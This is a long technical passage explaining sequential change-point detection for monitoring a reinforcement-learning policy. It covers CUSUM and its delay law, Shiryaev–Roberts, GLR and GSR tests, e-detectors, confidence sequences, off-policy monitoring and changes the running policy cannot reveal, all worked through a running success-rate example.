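Setting h = log A guarantees an average run length of at least A. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, give a short proof using the likelihood ratio rather than its logarithm. When nothing has changed, this ratio averages exactly 1. In the example, a success multiplies the ratio by 0.5/0.9 and a failure multiplies it by 5, so the average factor is 0.9 × (0.5/0.9) + 0.1 × 5 = 1.

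The running product of the ratios therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and places only fair bets. The gambler reaches 1,000 with probability at most 1/1,000, since otherwise the expected wealth would exceed 1. A wealth of 1,000 corresponds to a score of log 1,000 = 6.91. By the same argument, each fresh start of the test ends in a false alarm with probability at most 1/A. The test therefore goes through at least A fresh starts on average before a false alarm, and since each lasts at least one episode, this takes at least A episodes on average.

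The guarantee holds exactly for any A, but it is conservative. With h = 6.91, the true average run length in the example is about 7,400. One reason is that a fresh start lasts more than one episode on average. Another is that the score usually jumps past the threshold, as it did at 7.31 in the run above, so a false alarm takes more misleading evidence than the threshold requires. Wang and Xie derive a correction factor for large thresholds that accounts for both effects.

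Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021) use the same rule for a learning program in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection*. Each step's evidence comes from the next state and the reward, and the threshold is |log α| for a chosen false-alarm rate α, which equals log A.

### The logarithmic delay law

After the change, the score gains D per episode on average, so it needs about h/D episodes to climb from zero to h. With h = log A, this gives the delay law:

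delay ≈ log A / D

Wald's identity makes the argument precise by equating the expected total at the alarm with the average step times the expected number of steps. If the program never reset the score, the total at the alarm would be h plus the overshoot, so the expected delay would be (h + average overshoot)/D. Resets can only raise the score, so CUSUM's alarm comes no later than it would without them. In the example, the last step before an alarm is always a failure, so the overshoot is at most 1.61 and the average delay is at most (6.91 + 1.61)/0.51, or about 17 episodes.

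| Fall in success rate | D | Delay at A = 1,000 | Delay at A = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.51 | 14 | 27 |
| 0.6 to 0.5 | 0.020 | 340 | 680 |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay. Each tenfold increase in run length adds about 4.5 episodes to the delay for the large fall and about 113 for the small one. The size of the change affects the delay far more than the run length does, because D shrinks roughly with the square of the difference between the two rates. Failures are also rare at a success rate of 0.9, so each one is stronger evidence of a change than it would be at 0.6, where failures are common. The best choice of A depends on how harmful delays and false alarms are.

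The law describes how the delay grows with A, but it can be quite inaccurate for short run lengths. In the first row, a threshold of h = 6.91 gives a true average delay of 13.7 episodes, close to the formula. But it also gives a run length of 7,400, and lowering the threshold to about 4.9 gives the intended run length of 1,000 with a delay of only about 10 episodes. The difference is greater for the small fall, where a threshold of 6.91 gives a run length of roughly 60,000 and a delay of about 300. Adjusting the threshold for a true run length of 1,000 reduces that delay to about 110. Wang and Xie state h/D as a lower limit on CUSUM's delay, but the delay of 300 is already below h/D, so the limit is reliable only for very large thresholds.

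### What Lorden, Moustakides and Lai proved

Gary Lorden published the first worst-case theory in 1971. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) recounts that much of his early work on the subject came out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Assuming independent observations with one known distribution before the change and another after it, Lorden proved that no test with an average run length of at least A can have a worst-case delay much below log A / D when A is large. The ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the best possible one approaches 1 as A grows.

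In 1986, Moustakides removed the restriction to large A by showing that CUSUM has exactly the smallest possible delay, by Lorden's definition, for independent observations with known distributions. *Quickest Change Detection with a Censoring Sensor in the Minimax Setting* (2014) notes that this holds for any required run length above 1. In the example, the delay of about 10 episodes at a true run length of 1,000 is therefore the shortest any test could achieve by that measure.

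In 1998, Lai extended the large-A result to dependent observations, such as successive states in a Markov decision process. The main condition is that the average evidence per observation after the change settles at a constant I, which replaces D in the delay law. Lai's lower limit applies to Pollak's delay as well as Lorden's. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (Chen, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a changing decision process and points out that I depends on the policy that is running.

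Lai's proof, which Veeravalli and Banerjee sketch, shows why no test with an average run length of at least A can avoid a detection delay that grows with log A. For any such test, there is some stretch of m episodes in which the probability of a false alarm is at most m/A. Suppose the change happens at the start of that stretch. Data whose total evidence for the change is below v are at most eᵛ times as probable with the change as without it, so the test raises an alarm during the stretch on such weak evidence with probability at most eᵛ × m/A. If v is slightly below log A, this probability is close to zero when A is large. The test can therefore rarely raise an alarm before the evidence is close to log A, and the evidence grows by about D per episode.

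For Pollak's delay, CUSUM is optimal only in the limit of large A, and the exact solution for a given run length was an open problem for decades. Tajer (2026), in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, solved it for independent observations. The solution includes a simple formula for successes and failures when the required run length is short. For "always A", the formula shows that raising an alarm at the first failure is exactly optimal for a run length of 10, with an average delay of 2 episodes, compared with 4.5 under the delay law. In general, the optimal test updates a likelihood-ratio score with weights and thresholds that may vary over time. The practical gain seems small, at least for bell-curve data, where Tajer calculated a maximum improvement of about 2% over the best-tuned classical test for a run length of 10.

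### When the change time has a prior

Shiryaev's formulation, from the early 1960s, treats the change-point as random with a known distribution. In the standard version, a change that has not yet happened occurs in the next episode with a fixed probability ρ. The program can then calculate pₙ, the probability that the change has already happened given everything observed so far. With L for the likelihood ratio of the new outcome, the update is

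p̃ = pₙ + (1 − pₙ)ρ,  pₙ₊₁ = p̃L / (p̃L + 1 − p̃)

The first step allows for a change in the next episode, and the second applies Bayes' rule. If ρ = 0.001 and L = 5 for a failure, one failure in the first episode raises the probability of a change from 0.1% to 0.5%, and six failures in a row raise it to 95%.

Shiryaev's test raises an alarm once pₙ, the probability that the change has already happened, reaches 1 − α, so the alarm is false with probability at most α. If the test's false-alarm probability is exactly α, no other test with a false-alarm probability of at most α has a shorter average delay. α is the probability of an alarm before the change, whereas the false-alarm rate 1/A is measured in alarms per episode. The delay is averaged over the prior, so a test can have a short average delay and still be slow to detect a change at an unlikely time.

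As α approaches zero, the average delay approaches |log α| / (D + |log(1 − ρ)|). The second term in the denominator is the evidence that comes from the passing of time. If it is much larger than D, the test works almost like a timer, regardless of the data. For rare changes and moderate α, the formula underestimates the delay. With α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.001, it gives about 6 episodes for "always A". But the odds of a change start at about 1 to 1,000 and must reach 19 to 1, which takes evidence of about log 19,000 = 9.9, or about 19 episodes.

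Reducing false alarms adds about as much delay here as in the worst-case theory. Veeravalli and Banerjee ran simulations with ρ = 0.01 and bell-curve data whose mean shifts by one standard deviation (D = 0.5). Lowering the false-alarm probability by a factor of 1,000, from 0.56% to 0.00056%, raised the average delay from 13.9 to 27.6 observations.

The prior is an advantage when someone has good grounds for it, such as a long record of how often similar machines fail. When jumps come without notice and without such a record, a wrong ρ invalidates the limit on false alarms. Letting ρ shrink to zero removes the prior and leads to the Shiryaev–Roberts test, whose score is

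R₀ = 0,  Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × Lₙ

This score adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change-points, while CUSUM takes the largest. When nothing has changed, R grows by exactly 1 per episode on average, so its expected value at the alarm equals the expected alarm time. A threshold of A on R therefore guarantees an average run length of at least A, without requiring a prior.

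## Tests that work when the distributions are unknown

CUSUM requires the success rates before and after the jump. The program can estimate the first from its record, but nobody knows the second in advance, and a bad guess can make the test almost useless. For example, the version tuned to a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 mostly misses a fall to 0.8. Later tests work without one or both rates. Some look for any change in the average return, while others check only whether it has dropped below a level that matters. The choice between them greatly affects the delay.

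### Comparing every split of the record

The generalized likelihood ratio test (GLR) replaces the unknown rates with estimates. After n episodes, it considers every way of splitting the record into an older part and a newer part. For each split, it asks how much better two separate success rates explain the outcomes than a single rate does. In *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) write the evidence for a split after episode k as

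GLRₖ = k × kl(p̂_old, p̂_all) + (n − k) × kl(p̂_new, p̂_all)

where p̂_old, p̂_new and p̂_all are the observed success rates in the older part, the newer part and the whole record. The function kl(p, q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of success rate p from success rate q, so kl(0.5, 0.9) = 0.51 is the D of the delay law.

The test raises an alarm when the largest GLRₖ reaches a threshold. For normally distributed returns with variance σ², kl(p, q) becomes (p − q)²/(2σ²).

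Suppose "always A" succeeds in 90 of its first 100 episodes and in 10 of the next 20. The overall rate is 100/120 = 0.83, so the evidence for a change after episode 100 is 100 × 0.018 + 20 × 0.294 = 7.7. With both rates given, the CUSUM evidence from the same 20 episodes would be 10.2. The GLR evidence is lower because the test also considers whether a single rate between the two could explain all the episodes.

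The generalized Shiryaev–Roberts test (GSR) adds up the evidence over all splits instead of taking the best one. Its statistic is

log( exp(GLR₁) + exp(GLR₂) + … + exp(GLRₙ₋₁) )

Summing over the splits counts evidence that several neighbouring splits share, which is common because the exact change-point is usually unclear. But the sum is less than n times its largest term, so the GSR statistic exceeds the GLR statistic by less than log n. *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) sets the GSR threshold exactly log n higher than the GLR threshold, so its GSR test can never raise an alarm before its GLR test does.

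Both tests take a lot of computation over long runs. CUSUM updates one number per episode, while the GLR test rechecks every split of the data. Wang and Xie describe the usual remedy of keeping only a window of recent observations. Shin and colleagues point out that the best window length depends on the size of the change, which is unknown.

### Latency and the record needed before a change

Huang and Veeravalli evaluate these tests differently from the classical theory. They fix a horizon of T episodes and require the probability of any false alarm within it to be at most δ_F. They replace the average delay with the latency, which is the smallest number d such that the test detects a change within d episodes with probability at least 1 − δ_D. This bound must hold for every change-point except those in the first m episodes and those too close to the horizon to leave d episodes.

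The m excluded episodes are the required pre-change sample. If the change comes in episode 3, the program has almost nothing to compare the new outcomes with, and more new data cannot fully make up for this. For example, with 100 old episodes at a 90% success rate and unlimited new ones at 50%, the evidence for the correct split levels off at about 100 × kl(0.9, 0.5) = 37. For δ_F = 0.05, the threshold Huang and Veeravalli prove safe is already about 50 after 120 episodes and keeps rising, so the program would probably never detect this change.

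For the bell-curve version of the statistic, a change of size Δ with m episodes before it and d after it produces average evidence of about

(Δ² / 2σ²) / (1/m + 1/d)

The shorter of the two stretches therefore limits the evidence. Huang and Veeravalli's bound has the same form, with a factor of four to allow for noise. If δ_F is no larger than δ_D, their latency d satisfies, apart from rounding,

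1/m + 1/d = Δ² / (8σ²β)

where β is the threshold at the horizon. It applies to returns whose noise has tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with variance σ², and any return between 0 and 1 qualifies with σ² = 1/4.

For the fall from 0.9 to 0.5, with T = 10,000 and both error probabilities at 1%, β is about 74. The bound then applies only if more than 931 episodes precede the change. With about 1,860 pre-change episodes, the guaranteed latency is also about 1,860 episodes, and it falls towards 931 as the pre-change record becomes extremely long. If the old rate is known exactly, no pre-change episodes are needed and the guaranteed latency is about 220.

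Both m and d grow with log T because the program runs a new test after every episode. The total probability of a false alarm must stay below δ_F, so later tests need ever smaller error probabilities, and the threshold therefore contains a multiple of log(n^1.5/δ_F). Evidence grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so when the threshold rises with log T, the number of samples needed does too. In the example, a horizon ten times as long adds about 123 episodes to the minimum of 931. Huang and Veeravalli had shown earlier that even a test that is given both distributions has a latency of order log T when its false-alarm limit covers the whole horizon, so no test can avoid this kind of growth entirely.

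The constants in these bounds are pessimistic. Huang and Veeravalli simulated normally distributed data whose mean shifts by one standard deviation, with 200,000 trials per setting and horizons from 5,000 to 100,000. The measured latencies grew logarithmically, as predicted, but were below the bounds. The gap was widest when both distributions were unknown. To limit computation, they considered only the most recent 700 or so splits. They did not simulate the GSR test, for which this shortcut was unavailable.

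### E-detectors

The GLR threshold is hard to calibrate because the test fits its rates to the same data that it then judges. Shin and colleagues instead build a score whose average growth is under control from the start. The score M begins at 0, is never negative, and depends only on the outcomes so far. It is an e-detector if, whenever nothing has changed,

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping time τ, meaning every rule that decides when to stop from the outcomes so far. The inequality must hold for every distribution that counts as "no change", and there may be infinitely many of them.

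The Shiryaev–Roberts score is one example, and the argument for its run length carries over to all the others. Let τ be the first episode in which M reaches A. If there is some chance that this never happens, the average run length is infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise M_τ is at least A, so

A ≤ E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

and the average run length is at least A. This holds for any A, without simulation and without letting A grow large.

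An e-detector also limits early false alarms. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that the probability of a false alarm in the first t episodes is at most t/A. With A = 1,000, this probability is at most 10% over 100 episodes. This rules out the earlier example of a test that raises half its false alarms in the first episode. Ramdas also proves a converse, that any alarm rule satisfying P(alarm by σ) ≤ E[σ]/A for every stopping time σ is exactly the rule produced by some e-detector with threshold A.

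To see how to construct one, suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that people will tolerate a policy as long as its average return is at least a floor b. The score is

M_t = (1 + λ(b − X_t)) × (M_{t−1} + 1),  M₀ = 0

where X_t is the return in episode t and λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1/(1 − b). The upper limit on λ keeps the first factor from becoming negative when X_t = 1. If the expected return, given everything so far, is at least b, the factor averages at most 1. The score then rises by at most 1 per episode on average, which gives E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ].

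The score again behaves like a gambler's money. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) develops this analogy for sequential tests in general. This gambler receives one unit before each episode and stakes everything on a low return, with λ setting how aggressive the bet is. The bets are fair or unfavourable as long as the average return is at least b, so a large fortune is evidence that the average has fallen below b.

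The construction requires no model of the returns. They don't have to be independent or have the same distribution, and the policy's average return can vary as long as it stays above the floor. The GLR test, however, treats a slow improvement from 0.85 to 0.9 as a change.

### Testing against a floor of 70%

In the running example, the natural floor for "always A" is the fallback's success rate, so b = 0.7. If the success rate falls to 0.5, the best choice is λ = 0.95, which multiplies the gambler's money by 1.67 after a failure and by 0.71 after a success. With the swap at episode 6 and the same outcomes that triggered the CUSUM alarm in episode 12, the score changes as follows.

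| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | S | S | F | S | S | F | S | F | F | S | F | F |
| M | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 11 | 20 | 15 | 27 | 46 |

With A = 1,000, it would take six more failures in a row for the score to reach the threshold and trigger an alarm.

After the fall, the logarithm of the gambler's money grows on average by

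0.5 × log 1.67 + 0.5 × log 0.71 = 0.087

per episode, so the delay law gives log 1,000 / 0.087, or about 79 episodes. For CUSUM tuned to a fall from 0.9 to 0.5, it gives 14. The formula overstates the e-detector's delay, because the new money that arrives in every episode also helps. The true average is about 50 episodes, compared with about 10 for CUSUM at a true run length of 1,000. Either way, the floor test takes roughly five times as long.

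The difference arises because the floor test has to distinguish 0.5 from 0.7, the least favourable rate that it still accepts, while CUSUM distinguishes 0.5 from 0.9. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove that no cleverer test can avoid this cost. If a test has an average run length of at least A for every acceptable distribution, its worst-case delay by Pollak's definition cannot be much below

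log A / KL_inf

when A is large. KL_inf is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from any acceptable one. Here it is kl(0.5, 0.7) = 0.087, exactly the growth rate of the best bet. The lower bound assumes independent observations with one distribution before the change and another after it.

In return, the floor test almost never raises an alarm while "always A" still succeeds 90% of the time. The guaranteed average run length of 1,000 episodes is for a policy whose success rate is exactly at the floor. At 90%, the average is many millions of episodes.

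### When the size of the fall is unknown

The best λ depends on the new success rate, so nobody can choose it in advance. For successes and failures, it equals (b − q)/(b(1 − b)), where q is the new rate. If λ is too large for a small fall, the gambler loses money. With λ = 0.95 and a new rate of 0.65, the logarithm of the gambler's money falls by about 0.04 per episode on average, so the policy could stay below the floor for a long time without an alarm. With λ = 0.24, the best value for that rate, the money grows slowly, and the delay law gives a detection delay of about 1,200 episodes. Most of that delay is unavoidable because 0.65 is hard to tell from 0.70.

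The program can average e-detectors that use different values of λ. The average is also an e-detector, so the threshold A stays valid. If one of four equally weighted values is right for the actual fall, the average reaches A no later than that value's score reaches 4A, which adds at most log 4 / 0.087, or about 16 episodes, to the delay-law figure. Ram and Ramdas mix infinitely many values and show that the delay then approaches log A / KL_inf for every new distribution with a mean beyond the limit. Shin and colleagues warn that taking the best λ in hindsight instead of the average would generally break the guarantee.

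The limits on delay require more assumptions than the limit on false alarms. Shin and colleagues assume that the outcomes after the change are independent of those before it and follow a process that is itself stable over time. Their explicit formula also requires the new outcomes to be independent of one another with a common distribution:

delay ≤ log A / g + v / g² + 1

where g is the average growth of the logarithm per episode and v is its variance. For a single bet with λ = 0.95, the limit is about 104 episodes. It applies to the worst case over all change-points. If outcomes after the change depend on one another or keep drifting, the run-length guarantee survives but this formula does not.

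Alarms come faster when returns vary less. If a policy returned exactly 0.5 in every episode, rather than 1 half the time and 0 the other half, the gambler could bet the maximum, λ = 3.33, and the score would pass 1,000 after 12 episodes. With that λ, however, a single return of 1 would wipe out the accumulated score.

Shin and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation in which a success rate rose from 0.5 to 0.6, with a target run length of 500. CUSUM, given both rates, had a worst average delay of 91 episodes. The GLR test, given only the old rate, had the longest at 124, even though its threshold was tuned exactly in the simulation. The e-detector that sums over starting points, with its untuned threshold of A, fell between the two, and it often detected late changes faster than CUSUM. They also applied e-detectors to the point differences of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball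 team that improved sharply after LeBron James returned in 2014. With A = 1,000, the summing version raised an alarm in March 2015, while the version that takes the maximum over starting points, as CUSUM does, did not raise one until February 2016.

### Confidence sequences when the old average is unknown

A floor test doesn't require knowing the policy's former success rate, but a test for any change has to estimate that rate from the record. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) do this with confidence sequences in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one per episode, that all contain the true average simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a single sample size chosen beforehand.

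One method starts a new confidence sequence in every episode, keeps updating the old ones, and raises an alarm when no single value lies in all the current intervals. For example, if an older sequence has narrowed to 0.80 to 0.95 and a recent one covers 0.30 to 0.75, no constant success rate fits both, so either the success rate has changed or one of the intervals is wrong.

The average run length is at least 1/α. If nothing has changed, an alarm requires at least one sequence to have excluded the true average, and each does so with probability at most α. The number of sequences that have excluded it, multiplied by 1/α, is an e-detector because each sequence contributes at most 1 to the expected value. This e-detector is at least 1/α whenever the alarm sounds. Nobody can compute it, since it depends on the true average, but the proof only requires that it exists. *Sequential change detection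 via backward confidence sequences* (2023), also by Shekhar and Ramdas, describes an earlier version that ran one sequence forwards in time and others backwards. That version guaranteed only about half the run length, and reversing time usually required independent observations.

The delay is short only if the old sequences have had time to narrow. For returns between 0 and 1, the bound that Shekhar and Ramdas prove requires at least

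64 log(64/(Δ²α)) / Δ²

episodes before the change. That is about 5,200 for a fall of 0.4 with α = 0.001, although the method may well work with fewer. The delay is then of order log(1/(αK))/K, where K is the smallest divergence of the new distribution from any whose average lies within Δ/2 of the old one. For the fall from 0.9 to 0.5, the closest such average is 0.7, so K is 0.087, as in the floor test. If someone specifies a range of acceptable averages, the same method becomes a floor test and needs no pre-change sample.

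Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, recover the faster rate. For every candidate success rate θ, their program runs a separate e-detector that bets against θ. The overall score is the smallest of these:

D_t = smallest value over θ of M_t(θ)

The program raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence against every constant rate. If nothing has changed, the true rate is among the candidates and the smallest score cannot exceed the true rate's score, so the run length is again at least A. After a fall from 0.9 to 0.5, the long record from before the fall provides evidence against candidates far from 0.9, and the new episodes provide evidence against candidates near 0.9. The new evidence grows at the rate kl(0.5, 0.9) = 0.51, so the delay approaches log A / 0.51, the same as for CUSUM with both rates given.

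This result holds only for late changes. The stable stretch before the change must be much longer than log A, though its logarithm must be small compared with log A. A worst case over all change-points would make no sense here, because if the rate changes before the first episode, the record looks exactly like one from an environment that has always been at 0.5, which counts as "no change". The computation also grows over time, because each episode adds a new starting point for every candidate θ.

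Saha and Ramdas also give a version that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to α, instead of limiting how often false alarms occur. It gives later starting points less weight, so its delay grows with the logarithm of the time of the change. It also has some probability of never detecting a change, which makes its average delay infinite.

### Any change or only harmful change

An alarm on any change can thus come after about 14 episodes, given a long stable record, while an alarm on harm takes about 79 by the same formula. At 0.2 lost successes per episode, waiting for the alarm on any change loses about 3 successes, and waiting for the alarm on harm loses about 16. Judged only by lost successes during the delay, the faster alarm is clearly better.

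But many changes are harmless. If the success rate of "always A" fell from 0.9 to 0.75, it would still beat the fallback's 0.7. A CUSUM test tuned to a fall to 0.5 would still raise an alarm within about 100 episodes on average, and switching to the fallback would lose 5 successes per 100 episodes. A two-sided test would also react to improvements. If small jumps were frequent, a program that abandoned its policy at each one would spend much of its time on the fallback. The floor test would ignore these harmless changes.

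The floor can also be set higher to catch large falls sooner.

| Floor b | Growth rate after a fall to 0.5 | Delay at A = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.087 | 79 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 31 |
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 14 |

At b = 0.9, the delay is the same as CUSUM's, but the guarantee covers only policies that succeed at least 90% of the time. If the true rate was 88% all along and the observed rate was higher by chance, false alarms could occur more often than once per 1,000 episodes. A floor of b = 0.8 leaves some room for such errors and more than halves the delay compared with a floor of 0.7, but it causes some alarms when the rate settles between 0.7 and 0.8.

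The floor test assumes that the fallback still succeeds 70% of the time. If a jump lowered "always A" to 65% and the fallback to 50%, the alarm would switch the program to a worse policy. If a jump raised the fallback to 95%, "always A" could stay above the floor, and the test would never detect that the fallback was now better. A test for any change uses no such fixed reference, but it can detect only changes that affect the outcomes it monitors.

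Harm is the better criterion for deciding whether to stop running a policy, provided that people have good reason to trust the floor. When choosing data for a safety test, it is better to detect any change, because episodes from before even a harmless change can lead to a wrong certification. A program can therefore run both tests. An alarm on any change would stop it from using the old record for new certificates, while only an alarm on harm would make it switch to the fallback. If both tests are e-detectors with threshold A, the average time to the first false alarm from either is at least A/2.

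### Monitoring a policy that is not running

All these calculations assume that the monitored policy is the one running, so its returns need no correction. To monitor another policy, the program must multiply each return by its importance weight, which keeps the average correct but widens the range and increases the variance.

Suppose the program is choosing actions by coin toss and tests whether "always A" still succeeds at least 70% of the time. The weighted return is 2 if the coin picks A and A succeeds, and 0 otherwise. The floor test still works, but λ can now be at most 1/(2 − 0.7) = 0.77, because a larger λ would make the wealth negative after a return of 2. If A's true success rate has fallen to 0.5, the best bet's growth rate is only 0.023 per episode, and the delay rises from 79 episodes to about 298.

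Monitoring failures instead of successes helps. The weighted failure, w × (1 − X), should average at most 0.3, and the program can bet that it is higher:

M_t = (1 + λ(w_t(1 − X_t)/0.3 − 1)) × (M_{t−1} + 1),  0 ≤ λ ≤ 1

The first factor is never negative, however large the weight, so this version needs no upper limit on the weights. The delay drops to about 204 episodes. Shin and colleagues list several such conditions under which e-detectors for an average exist, including returns bounded on only one side and returns with only two or three finite moments. Capping very large weights is also safe here because it can only lower the average failure score, which cannot cause extra false alarms. If the program monitors successes instead, capping lowers the average success rate and can cause a false alarm by itself.

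In the earlier case of ten coin tosses per episode, where the weight can reach 1,024, even the failure version would take about 128,000 episodes to detect a fall from 70% to 50%. Almost every episode has a weight of zero and so provides no evidence about the policy, whatever the value of λ.

The GLR test is affected more, at least in its proved guarantees, because its threshold condition uses σ², and the standard value for σ² grows with the square of the range. A maximum weight of 2 quadruples the required samples, so the minimum of 931 episodes becomes about 3,700. With a maximum weight of 1,024, the standard value is about 262,000, although the actual variance is only about 920 at a success rate of 90%. The kl formula for successes and failures also no longer applies directly, because the weighted returns are not limited to 0 and 1. The variance also depends on which policy gathers the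 data, so switching policies can disturb a test that assumes constant variance.

Confidence sequences for averages also require a known range, so the program must divide the weighted returns by the largest possible weight. When that weight is 2, this shrinks a fall of 0.4 to 0.2 and raises the pre-change sample required by Shekhar and Ramdas's bound from about 5,200 episodes to about 23,000. Their sequences for returns between 0 and 1 use the same kind of bets as the e-detector, so they can adapt to a variance that is small for that range. Episodes with zero weight still provide no evidence.

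## Changes that the current policy cannot reveal

The program observes only the outcomes of the actions it takes. If B's success rate collapses while the program runs "always A", the record is the same as it would have been without the collapse, so no test or threshold can detect the change. To detect it, the program has to try B, which may do the kind of harm that the certificate forbids.

### What to monitor

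A program can monitor several signals, each with its own blind spots.

| Signal | Changes it can miss | Harmless changes that can trigger an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | Changes that cancel out within or between episodes | A fall that leaves the policy better than the fallback |
| Rewards at each step | New transitions between equally rewarding states | Rewards that arrive earlier or later but add up to the same return |
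| State transitions | Changes in rewards alone | New transitions that affect no reward |
| Prediction errors of a learned model | Changes that leave the size of the errors the same | Outcomes that become noisier but no worse |
| Weighted returns of another policy | Changes in actions missing from the record | Changes that matter only to a policy nobody will run |

Even a large change can leave the distribution of returns the same. If the success rates of A and B swap while the coin-tossing fallback is running, for example, the fallback still succeeds 70% of the time. A program that scores A and B separately detects the swap easily. An episode with A provides 0.51 units of evidence on average and an episode with B provides 0.37, so the coin-tossing fallback averages 0.44 per episode. At an average run length of 1,000, the delay law gives an expected detection delay of about 16 episodes.

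For tasks with many steps, Banerjee, Liu and How recommend monitoring transitions in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016). They consider transitions more informative than rewards unless only the rewards change. However, monitoring transitions can require many tests. Gerogiannis and colleagues run a separate test for each reward and each possible next state, for every combination of state, action and step. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, they would need 2,200 tests. Keeping the overall run length at 1,000 would then require raising each threshold by about log 2,200 = 7.7, which roughly doubles the delay. Chen and colleagues monitor only rewards because a transition model becomes intractable even with a moderate number of state variables.

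Reducing transitions to a single prediction error can hide a change. If a model predicts that B succeeds with probability 0.5, the squared error is 0.25 after either a success or a failure, so it stays at 0.25 whatever B's true success rate becomes. If the model predicts 0.9 for A, the average squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.41 when A's success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Keeping the sign of the error makes changes in B's success rate detectable.

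### When a policy switch looks like a change

If the program switches from "always A" to the coin toss, its success rate drops from 90% to 70% even though the environment has not changed. The CUSUM test tuned to a fall from 90% to 50% would raise a false alarm within about 50 episodes on average.

In longer tasks the effect can also be gradual. *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change* (Dahlin, Bose and Veeravalli, 2022) treats each pairing of a policy with an environment as a separate Markov chain with its own long-run frequency of each state. Changing the policy, the environment or both moves the system to a different chain, and the frequencies take some time to settle. A test on rewards or visited states can't show whether the policy, the environment or both changed.

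Conditioning on the state and action removes the ambiguity. The probability of a record is a product of the policy's choices, π(a|s), and the environment's responses, T(s′|s, a). The likelihood ratio of a new environment T₁ to the old one T₀ is therefore

∏ π(a|s) T₁(s′|s, a) / ∏ π(a|s) T₀(s′|s, a) = ∏ T₁(s′|s, a) / T₀(s′|s, a)

The policy's probabilities cancel even if the program changes its policy, as long as it chooses each action based on the record so far. In the example, the program compares A's outcomes with A's old rate and B's with B's. Switching to the coin toss changes how often each comparison happens but not its average result.

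This works only if the recorded state includes everything relevant. Suppose A works less well in cold weather and the state omits the temperature. A new policy that picks A mostly in the early morning will then lower A's observed success rate without any change in the environment.

### Evidence depends on the actions

The policy still determines how fast evidence accumulates. Banerjee and colleagues write the constant I in Lai's version of the delay law as an information number I_π, because it depends on the policy. When the frequencies of states have settled, it equals

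I_π = Σ (share of steps with state s and action a) × D(s, a)

where D(s, a) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new next-state distribution from the old one. The delay is about log A / I_π, with A here the average run length.

The policy can greatly affect how long it takes to detect a change. Suppose a warehouse's daily demand follows a Poisson distribution whose mean rises from 2 items to 4, and the manager sees only how many items remain unsold. With one item in stock each morning, the manager learns only whether it sold, which was already likely before the change, so the evidence is about 0.09 per day. With five items in stock, it is about 0.67. At a run length of 1,000, the delay law gives a delay of 79 days with one item and 10 days with five. Yet stocking one item may be more profitable while demand is low.

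Banerjee and colleagues call this conflict the reward-detection trade-off and propose a policy with two thresholds to manage it. While the change score is below the lower threshold, the program runs the best policy for the old environment. Between the two thresholds, it picks the most informative action in each state. Above the upper threshold, it switches to the best policy for the new environment. The informative policy is greedy because it ignores whether an action leads to states where the next observation will be informative.

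Banerjee and colleagues tested the strategy on simulated inventory control, averaging costs over 1,000 runs per setting. With room for 20 items and the lowest penalty for lost sales, the average cost was 4,057 for a program that knew when the change happened, 4,980 for one that ran the old policy until a single alarm, and 4,579 for the two-threshold strategy. Across the three penalties, the strategy closed 40 to 43% of the gap between the other two programs, but only 29 to 38% with room for 10 items. The theory predicts this smaller gain, because the best information number was only 1.72 in the smaller warehouse, against 1.2 to 1.6 for the old policy. In the larger one it was 8.45, against about 3. They tuned the thresholds for the lowest cost, so a program without a simulator to tune them on might gain less.

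### Dormant changes

A change is dormant under a policy if it does not alter the probability distribution of what the program observes while following that policy. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) applies this definition to faults in parts of a machine that its current task does not use, and proposes targeted tests to find them.

No passive test can detect a dormant change better than chance. The reason is the same as for the first episode after a jump: the record has the same distribution with the change as without it, so

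Pr(alarm by episode n, with the change) = Pr(alarm by episode n, without it)

If a change does not affect the data that the current policy collects, a test with a 1% chance of a false alarm over 1,000 episodes also has a 1% chance of raising an alarm over the same episodes after the change. A program that raised alarms at random could do equally well. Collecting more data with the same policy never helps, although it does after a visible jump.

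A dormant change cannot affect the current policy's returns, but it can invalidate the certificate, because the certificate compares two policies. As with the floor test, the record of "always A" does not show whether the fallback has become better than "always A" or too poor to switch to after an alarm.

### Rare probes and long delays

Suppose the program picks B at random in a fraction ε of episodes and A otherwise, and B's success rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Episodes with A provide no evidence and episodes with B provide 0.37 on average. The average evidence per episode is 0.37ε, and the delay law becomes

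delay ≈ log A / (0.37 ε)

| Share of episodes with B | Delay at run length 1,000 | Successes lost per 1,000 episodes before the change |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38 | 200 |
| 10% | 188 | 40 |
| 1% | 1,880 | 4 |
| 0% | No better than chance | 0 |

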